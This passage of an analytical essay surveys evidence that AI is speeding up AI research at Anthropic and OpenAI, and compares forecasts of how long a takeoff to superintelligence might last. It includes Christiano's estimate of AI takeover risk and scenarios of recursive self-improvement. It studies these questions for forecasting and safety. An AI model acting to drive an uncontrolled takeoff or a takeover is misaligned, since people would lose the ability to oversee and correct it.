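Anthropic's unreleased models help show whether the change was a single jump or a lasting increase in pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that the Mythos jump might be temporary, because Anthropic might have used more compute than usual. The newer internal models make a temporary jump less likely, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup.

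The estimate could still be too high. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was fairly slow, which makes later progress look faster, and newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks are also becoming too easy to distinguish the best models from each other. All of them use well-specified tasks, so METR is unsure how far the result applies to messier work.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

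METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, so AI's share must have grown over the following year.

One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence either.

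AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". The speedup so far therefore comes mainly from AI helping people, whereas in models of an intelligence explosion it comes from a fully automated workforce.

METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not describe them publicly. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

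Two other details affect how far readers can rely on METR's judgment. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

The 80% figure deserves less weight than the 1.9 figure because METR published enough to show how it measured the pace, but most of its reasons for crediting AI are redacted. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but most of the reasons for that finding are redacted too.

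In a document published in August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in its public assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured the models' improvement.

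The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it did not think they posed a high risk of catastrophe.

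### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimates this speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report.

She first separates software from training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add up. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, any speedup has to come from software. If each used to provide half of the growth, software has to improve three times as fast for the total growth rate to double, because ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. If software used to provide two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

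Cotra's estimate is also 2.5 to 3. She widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it. This step assumes that the capability index tracks effective compute, with each tenfold increase in compute adding about the same number of points.

The second step separates the researchers from their experiments. Cotra assumes that research labor and experiment compute matter about equally:

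pace of software progress = c × √labor × √experiment compute

where *c* is a constant. If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling the pace of software progress takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. That gives a labor uplift of four to nine.

The answer depends heavily on giving labor and compute equal weights. If labor had an exponent of 0.4 and compute 0.6, the required uplift would be about 6 to 16. With the weights reversed, it would be about 3 to 6. In the formula, enough labor can also make up for any shortage of compute, which is a disputed point in the debate over compute bottlenecks.

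The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, hiring and growing compute were enough to keep progress steady. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, but the human workforce still grows at about its old rate. AI therefore has to provide more and more uplift to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the uplift is about tenfold after several months, though she considers a much higher or lower figure plausible.

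If her reasoning is right, the pace of progress would gradually fall back from twice its old level unless each new model helped researchers more than the last.

A tenfold uplift is much more valuable than giving every researcher nine assistants. Cotra compares it to putting researchers in a bubble where they experience ten days for every day outside, so that they do everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and talking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a similar definition, called serial labor acceleration. A fourfold acceleration would mean that Anthropic's AI was as valuable to it as having employees who worked four times as fast without AI. The post called it very unlikely that AI was already helping Anthropic that much.

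### Twelvefold or 1.3-fold

Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate fits what Anthropic's employees report. Employees voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, and on average they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

People often report much larger gains in speed than in value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. Someone who uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take is working ten times as fast, but the nine extra charts may be worth very little. METR also saw reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. The same month, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way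 it framed its questions.

Code output is easier to measure than how productive people feel. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nonetheless calculated that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

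Tadepalli once used a sevenfold uplift to explain METR's findings, but now considers it implausible. He calculates that if AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 98% of them, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its best models. The 98% figure assumes that quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the pace of their work, so a sevenfold speedup is worth as much as having 49 times as many people.

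In an OpenAI survey of its researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of their team's compute to use current AI instead of GPT-5.2. On Tadepalli's assumptions, this implies an uplift of only about 1.3.

That figure measures something narrower than the Slack polls, though. GPT-5.2 was already useful for research, and the 1.3 excludes whatever uplift it provided. If GPT-5.2 made researchers twice as fast as they were without AI, the total uplift would be about 2.6. OpenAI's answers also come from a different company than the polls. They are still better evidence, because people asked what they would give up have to think about the value of the whole job.

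Tadepalli's own experience shows how an exaggerated answer can feel true. With AI, he wrote an explainer on METR's report in eight hours, and he thinks it would otherwise have taken a full working week. He was tempted to call that a fivefold uplift, but it applied to one task, not his whole job.

### What AI does on its own

AI companies also measure how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, introduced an index for this. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude studied how people did them, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

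In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means it could do most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Claude rated its own role, so the exact figures may be wrong, but a constant bias wouldn't explain the increase.

Even a large rise in automation can produce only a modest speedup. If the 26% had previously taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from tasks that people and AI still do together.

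OpenAI measures how often its agents finish research tasks without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depends on the kind of work. As EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

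OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, but warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of agent activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures how long agents run, not what they discover.

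### More compute for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the explanation for the speedup, but Tadepalli notes that it did not rule out faster growth in *experiment* compute. Cotra's calculation and Tadepalli's own earlier one both assume that experiment compute stayed on its previous trend.

He thinks that assumption is almost certainly wrong. A company whose researchers get more done should give them more compute to test their ideas, so it would be strange for Anthropic not to do this if it saw a large uplift from AI. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI uplift stays the same. The lower uplifts implied by OpenAI's survey contribute a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher, and thinks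 experiment compute explains about as much of Anthropic's speedup as AI does.

If the two factors multiply, the speedup is only about 1.4. That matches METR's result when it included all developers' models, but is well short of 1.9. For Tadepalli to be right, either Anthropic's true speedup must be near the low end of METR's range, or there must be other causes, such as hiring or better methods. He infers the extra experiment compute from what a sensible company would do, because Anthropic hasn't published the figures that could confirm it.

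If AI made the extra experiments worth running, their results are also partly due to AI. But a speedup that relies on moving chips into research can't continue for long. A company that already uses a third of its compute for experiments can at most triple them this way, and then needs more chips to run more.

Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic by the spring of 2026 but has since caught up in its public models. If better internal AI were the main cause of progress, the companies that had it should have pulled further ahead. This suggests that it isn't the main cause, but DeepMind could have caught up for other reasons, and its unreleased models may still be weaker.

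### An earlier speedup

Progress had already sped up before AI led much research. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested four measures in April: Epoch AI's own capabilities index, the length of tasks AI can complete, an index of math benchmarks, and a machine-learning test called WeirdML. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each curve predicted later results.

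Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was one straight line for older models and another for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, or because there was too little early data. The other three measures mostly cover math and programming, so progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

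This acceleration began with reasoning models in 2024. In February 2026, well over a year later, Claude was still leading less than 1% of Anthropic's research. A new way of training models can therefore speed up progress about as much as METR found at Anthropic, so the size of the recent speedup alone doesn't show that AI caused it.

Epoch AI also couldn't tell whether progress had moved once to a faster pace or would keep accelerating. On each measure, several curves that kept getting steeper also fit the data well.

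### Doubled progress and the length of a takeoff

The same uncertainty affects what METR's result implies about takeoff. A year of doubled progress is consistent with very different futures. Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation with compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, and some forecasters have since moved their dates earlier.

The table starts from October 2026, with progress at twice its old pace. It shows how long it would take to make as much progress as five years would have brought at the old pace, on three invented paths:

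| What the pace does next | Time needed | Pace at the end, compared with before October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays the same | 30 months | 2 times |
| Doubles every year | 17 months | 5 times |
| Doubles in six months, then in three, then in six weeks, and so on | 11 months | 23 times |

If five years' worth of progress were enough to get from today's AI to superintelligence, the takeoff would take years on the first path. On the third, it would take most of a year, but the last two years' worth of progress would take less than eight weeks. The pace could also slow down again if the easy ideas ran out or Anthropic had no more chips to move into experiments.

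A takeoff of weeks would require a far greater speedup than anyone has measured. Ten doublings of software efficiency take four or five years at the recent rate. To fit them into 30 days, software would have to improve about 45 to 60 times as fast on average. If Cotra is right that software is now improving two to three times as fast as before, it would have to speed up another 15- to 30-fold.

It might be hard to tell early on which path AI was following. In the first six months, the first path would bring one year's worth of progress at the old rate, and the third would bring about 1.4 years' worth. METR's estimates for the past year differ by more than that gap, depending on how it analyzes the data. By the end of those six months, more than half the time on the third path would have passed.

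## How long forecasters expect the transition to take

Most published forecasts about advanced AI are dates. "Superintelligence by 2030" describes when a takeoff would end, but the takeoff could last three years or three weeks. Estimating its length requires forecasts for two milestones, preferably by the same person. During 2026, several prominent forecasters moved their dates earlier by years but changed their estimates of the takeoff's length much less.

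### Davidson's probabilities in 2023

In 2023, Davidson estimated how long a takeoff would last, measured from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. Assuming the second milestone arrives by 2100, he put the chance of a takeoff under three months at about 10%, under one year at 25%, under three years at 50% and under ten years at 80%. He called the 10% figure especially shaky.

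Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about how far apart the two milestones are. Davidson's best guess was that the gap is 10,000-fold in effective compute, which he expected to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff and possibly a hundredfold. At those rates, AI would cross the gap in two to six years. But human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and training a model three times as large takes about ten times as much compute. If the gap were only tenfold, AI would cross it in six to 17 months.

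The gap could also be much larger than 10,000-fold. Davidson noted that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that were far from able to automate the rest. AI might likewise do a fifth of today's tasks long before it can do the others.

Davidson expected the transition to take longer for AI research alone, measured from when 20% of its tasks are automated to when 100% are. He gave a 10% chance that this would take less than a year, a 30% chance of less than three years and a 70% chance of less than ten. AI research should be easier to automate than the economy as a whole, so this period starts earlier, before AI has sped up research very much.

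These probabilities probably assume too slow a transition now, even by Davidson's own method. His model originally put AGI around 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, both of which improved faster than he expected, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth in effective compute would also shorten the time from 20% to 100%.

### A year in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company that automates its own research and builds superintelligence in 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but their median dates were later, though readers often took the story as a prediction that it would happen in 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median matched the story's dates when they began writing but had moved later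 by the time they published.

The forecast of the takeoff's length is in a supplement. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, took as given that a *superhuman coder* would arrive in March 2027. This is an AI that does the coding part of AI research as well as the company's best engineer but 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human researcher. They then guessed how long people alone would need to reach each further milestone, and how much AI would speed up the work:

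| Step | Time needed by people alone | AI speedup over the step | Median dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 times | March to July 2027 |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | July to November 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | November 2027 to April 2028 |

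The *superintelligent AI researcher* is twice as far above the best human researcher as that person is above the company's median researcher. The 19 years of human work before that milestone would take about nine months at a 25-fold speedup and less than one month at a 250-fold speedup.

The expected research speedups are much smaller than the gains in raw labor. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to choose them.

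The median forecast for the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about a year. But the 80% range runs from three months to more than 70 years, mostly because nobody knows how hard the later steps are. For the last step, the estimated time for people working without AI ranged from 2.4 years to a million years. According to a note added later, the forecast relies substantially on intuition. It also assumes that training compute stops growing, which probably makes the slow end of the range too slow.

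*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress during 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the pace had been 70–90% of the scenario's.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced that forecast with the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI progress many times with different assumptions. It has three stages:

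1. **Automating coding.** This stage ends with an *automated coder*, an AI so useful for coding that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The first version dated this by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.
2. **Automating research judgment.** The forecasters call this judgment "research taste". It includes choosing a research direction, picking experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher, which makes it a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).
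3. **The explosion itself.** AI now does all the research, and passes TED-AI on the way to superintelligence.

The date of the automated coder says when the takeoff starts, and the other two stages determine how long it lasts.

By the third stage, the company has far more coding labor than it can use, because it doesn't have enough chips to run all the experiments. It can still go faster by choosing better experiments. So the outcome depends largely on whether AI's judgment improves faster than good ideas become harder to find.

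If judgment were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's effect on the speed of research would take 20% longer than the last under Lifland's median assumptions. In the earlier *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. If the first doubling took three months, the fifth would take about six months under Lifland's assumptions and about three weeks under those of *AI 2027*.

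Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. The new model also includes growth in the supply of chips, which keeps progress going even when the feedback loop dies out. It therefore gives lower probabilities than the old forecast to both very short and very long takeoffs.

Lifland's version of the model gave a 26% chance that going from an automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 43% chance of less than three years. His own forecast was faster, at 30% and 60%, which puts his median between one and three years. He thought the model left out ways AI could speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and that a company with unlimited research labor could turn to ideas that need fewer experiments.

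Kokotajlo also adjusted the model's results toward faster takeoffs. His median dates were 2030 for an automated coder and 2031 for SAR, which suggests that the second stage alone would take about a year. In the simulations, early takeoffs tend to be fast, but he wasn't sure this was right, because if AI takes longer to arrive, there will be far more chips by then, and the first system to cross the threshold could use all of them.

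In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead revised their forecasting model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They added the time it takes to train a new AI model before a company can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead went further in his personal forecast. The AI Futures Project explains that he thought real research has many sequential steps that a simplified model leaves out. He therefore gave a 25% chance that some such delay would make the passage from automated coder to TED-AI take at least six months. He also shortened many of the longest takeoffs, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production.

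Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027. His expected start of takeoff moved about two years earlier in eight months, while the modeled takeoff became slightly slower.

### The November 2026 update

Forecasters changed their dates again after METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone must have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% in the August model, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive in the group.

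All the authors now expect SAR to arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. In August, Kokotajlo gave SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

They checked the date of SAR with several simple extrapolations:

| What they extrapolate | Date of SAR |
| --- | --- |
| AI's research judgment, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
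| How much faster researchers say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| How much each extra point on a capability index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |

In a toy model by Davidson, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but only if software progress alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. Whether it can is one of the main questions in dispute.

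The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several use data from the same company over the same few months, and one relies on researchers' estimates of their own speed, which are probably too high. But most of the methods also leave out further speedup from automation, which would bring SAR sooner. They estimate only when the explosion begins, so the forecasters used the full model to look beyond SAR.

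They kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for SAR in those simulations is February 2027. The median moves later if they also require a speedup of only 1.2 times in May, because AI's contribution then grew more slowly than in most of the simulations that passed the November test.

Filtering tends to favor fast takeoffs as well as early ones, because assumptions that let AI help a lot now also let it help a lot later. In the December version, 17% of all simulations were at least as steep as *AI 2027*, compared with 35% of those with a superhuman coder in 2027. The results therefore depend heavily on the figure of 1.7. If Tadepalli is right that extra compute for experiments explains about as much of Anthropic's speedup as AI does, AI would contribute a factor of only about 1.4 to a doubled pace, and the filter would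 keep slower simulations.

The probabilities in the update imply a gap of months between SAR and TED-AI. If a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027, with every month equally likely, and TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, a gap of constant length would be about three and a half months. With chances of 60% and 35%, it would be five months, and with 85% and 65%, just under three. If SAR instead arrived in February, as in the filtered model, and TED-AI at the end of December, the gap would be about ten months.

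At that speed, most governments would see SAR and TED-AI as one event. The forecast also implies that AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else, which is disputed. If other fields need slow feedback from the real world, TED-AI could arrive years later than forecast even if the forecast for SAR is right.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028. He expects TED-AI or superintelligence to follow quickly. He also thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report, since much of the evidence had been public for months.

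### Christiano, then and now

In 2018 Christiano argued that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. In his November 2026 interview with Patel, he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He also put the risk of AI taking over within a year closer to 10% than 1%. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that it is urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or 12 months away.

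A forecast that superintelligence will arrive within a year also limits how long the transition can take. Today's AI can't yet do the most important parts of AI research on its own, so if the forecast is right, the transition from AI that needs human researchers to AI that far surpasses them will take less than a year.

Such a takeoff would probably count as fast by Christiano's 2018 test, under which a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The economy is still growing at about 3% a year, so if it first doubled in a single year in 2029, it would have to grow by more than 80% in 2028 for a four-year doubling to come first. The takeoff could still count as slow if superintelligence took several years to speed up the economy, but the shift in power might be over by then.

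Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. That seems right about the mechanism, since Christiano has long expected AI to speed up its own development. But he used to argue that slightly weaker AI would already have transformed the economy before superintelligence arrived. He now gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in the next year alone, which would leave hardly any time for that. He once gave about the same chance to a fast takeoff overall, so his total for a fast takeoff is presumably higher now.

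### Patel's change of mind

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He thinks it would compress so much progress into one year that AI would match the best human experts in every field soon afterwards. He expects this by 2030 and finds it plausible in 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In his reply to critics, he recalls having argued for a year and a half that AI's limited ability to learn on the job made it less useful.

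Patel changed his mind mainly because of mathematics. In 2023 AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians value a solved problem mostly for the theory it leads to, while AI companies mainly want a method that works. He adds that recent progress in AI has needed little new theory. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining ideas that already existed.

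That is a good argument for expecting the takeoff to start soon, but a weaker one for expecting it to be short, because better ideas don't remove the delays from training and gathering data in other fields.

### Longer transitions, or none

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in late November. Erdil puts the chance of a software-only explosion in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil uses "explosion" to mean something like ten years of progress in six months. He doubts that software could keep improving itself for that long with a fixed stock of chips and little new data from the world. Kokotajlo expects AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear quickly once research accelerates.

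Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is 14 years away. The takeoff he expects could be shorter than that, because AI could improve gradually the whole time or reach a barrier and then break through it in 2039. His forecasts for 2027 are still ambitious, and include AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest computer game store, and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

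Other skeptics, such as Naam, expect rapid progress but no explosion. In the survey of AI researchers, the forecast date for the full automation of labor was 69 years after the date for machines that outperform people at every task. That gap suggests an even longer transition, but in the adoption of AI more than in its capability.

### The forecasts compared

This table lists the forecasts from the shortest interval to the longest. Lengths marked with an asterisk are inferred from dates or probabilities.

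| Forecast | From | To | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | TED-AI | About 3 to 10 months* |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | SAR | Superintelligence | About 9 months* |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that can do all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Less than a year |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Today's AI | Superintelligence | One-in-three chance of less than a year |
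| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About a year |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best AI researchers | AI as good as the best experts in every field | A little over a year* |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | One to three years* |
| Davidson, 2023 | 20% of cognitive tasks | All cognitive tasks | Three years |
| Davidson, 2023 | 20% of AI research | All AI research | Three to ten years* |
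| Erdil, November 2026 | Today's AI | Full automation | About 14 years* |

Most of these forecasts are for a superintelligence that is much better than the best individual humans. Bostrom's "strong superintelligence", which surpasses all of humanity combined, would presumably take longer to reach.

None of these forecasters thinks a takeoff of weeks is most likely. It falls within the 10% that Davidson gives to less than three months and within the fastest tenth of Kokotajlo and Lifland's range, so each of them must have given less than 10% to a takeoff of under a month. The forecasts are also less independent than the number of rows suggests, because Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on several of them and used Davidson's work.

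The last step in the *AI 2027* story is the closest thing to a takeoff of weeks. The fictional company's AI goes from superintelligent AI researcher in November 2027 to superintelligence in December, although the authors' median estimate for that step was about five months. If research went 2,000 times as fast as people could manage alone, a week of it would equal about 38 years of human work. But even in the story, the company fully automates its coding eight months before that final month.

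## From superhuman software to change in the physical world

A data center could do decades' worth of research in a month without adding a single power plant, missile or robot. A company can load better software onto its chips in hours, but machines need materials, factories and workers or robots to assemble them. So AI could go from human level to far beyond it in months while the physical world changed over years. During those years, most factories, armies and power stations would still belong to whoever owned them before.

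### Years of progress per year

Cotra suggests measuring takeoff by its effect on physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and similar technologies over the past 20 years. She asks how many years of progress, at that pace, these fields would make in each calendar year if AI could do all their intellectual work in 2028.

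She describes three pictures:

- **Fast takeoff.** The number barely rises for some months, while AI improves its own software until it is unfathomably superhuman. Then it shoots up. Within months, weeks or days, AI creates technologies that would have taken people centuries, such as machines that build things atom by atom.
- **Slow takeoff.** AI progress can't feed on itself until machines also do the physical work behind AI. The number therefore starts rising earlier, before AI can do all of a scientist's thinking, and climbs more gradually. The world still becomes unrecognizable within years.
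- **No takeoff.** Research goes modestly faster, or AI merely keeps it from slowing down. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt AI could cause human extinction expect this.

In the fast scenario, a six-month lead in AI could become a centuries-long lead in weapons. If AI made research only 1.5 times as fast, the same lead would amount to nine months. In a footnote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra adds that a graph of AI's own abilities would rise quickly but smoothly. She chose physical technology instead because it better shows how takeoff would feel to people outside the AI companies.

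Little research supports the steep part of the fast takeoff scenario. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues, in reply to Cotra, that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying the number of AI workers and their equipment, and estimating how long they would need to build it. The only public example it identifies is researcher Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could double in weeks.

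### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, unless people agree to slow down. This period would begin soon after AI could match human researchers. MacAskill had earlier doubted that AI would bring explosive growth.

Their model resembles the one for the software loop, but covers technology in general. With their estimates of how much researchers duplicate each other's work and how quickly ideas get harder to find, research effort that grows 4% a year improves technology by about 1.25% a year. To go ten times as fast, the world needs about 21.5 times as much research effort immediately, and then 40% more each year to keep up with the harder ideas:

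21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620

Research effort has to rise about 600-fold in ten years. In the conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and there is no software explosion, but AI still becomes more efficient and companies still add chips to run it. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which produces more than 300 years of progress in the model.

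MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the need for laboratory work need not prevent rapid progress overall. They treat overall progress as an average across fields, so mathematics and computing could advance enormously even if particle physics made no progress. In other fields, AI could get more out of old data, use simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most useful experiments. To be safe, they assume that physical obstacles raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million.

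MacAskill and Moorhouse note in a footnote that the conclusion depends heavily on the form of the model. If many experiments have to happen one after another, each tenfold increase in researchers might add only a fixed amount to the pace of progress. Ten million times as much research effort would then raise technological growth to about 20% a year, only slightly above the 15% needed in this version, and ideas getting harder to find would lower it further. They concede that the case is then no longer clear. They credit the point to Trammell, who makes much the same objection to models of the software loop.

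An average can also hide how much progress there is in the fields that matter most for power, since a century of progress in mathematics wouldn't by itself give anyone a new missile. A century of progress in a decade averages only ten times the historical pace on Cotra's measure, far below her fast scenario, but it would still be very hard to govern. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would probably have led to a much riskier course.

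### Software, chip design and chip production

AI can improve AI by writing better software, designing better chips, or making more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, compare the resulting feedback loops:

| Loop | Main delay in each cycle | Chance that it could sustain acceleration alone | Possible gain in effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
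| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10 trillion-fold |
| Chip design | Many months to make a large stock of new chips | 65% | A further million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | A further 100,000-fold on Earth |

The software loop is the quickest but also the least likely to sustain acceleration. The estimated chance of sustaining it is 75% for software and chip design together, and 90% for all three loops. These estimates leave out regulation and conflict, and the possible gains are very uncertain. But they suggest that even if software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion, one could still happen over several years.

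Existing factories can start making a new chip design within weeks. Making as many chips as the world already has takes much longer. It would take about a year if production doubles as quickly as Nvidia's AI chip revenue did before 2025. A company could get enough chips for one large training run sooner by giving that run a bigger share of the supply.

The slower loops also involve more countries. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If AI also needed better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have influence, because their companies make chips or chipmaking equipment. If it needed many more factories, China and the Gulf states might play a large part, because they have strong industry and looser regulation.

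### Robots that build robots

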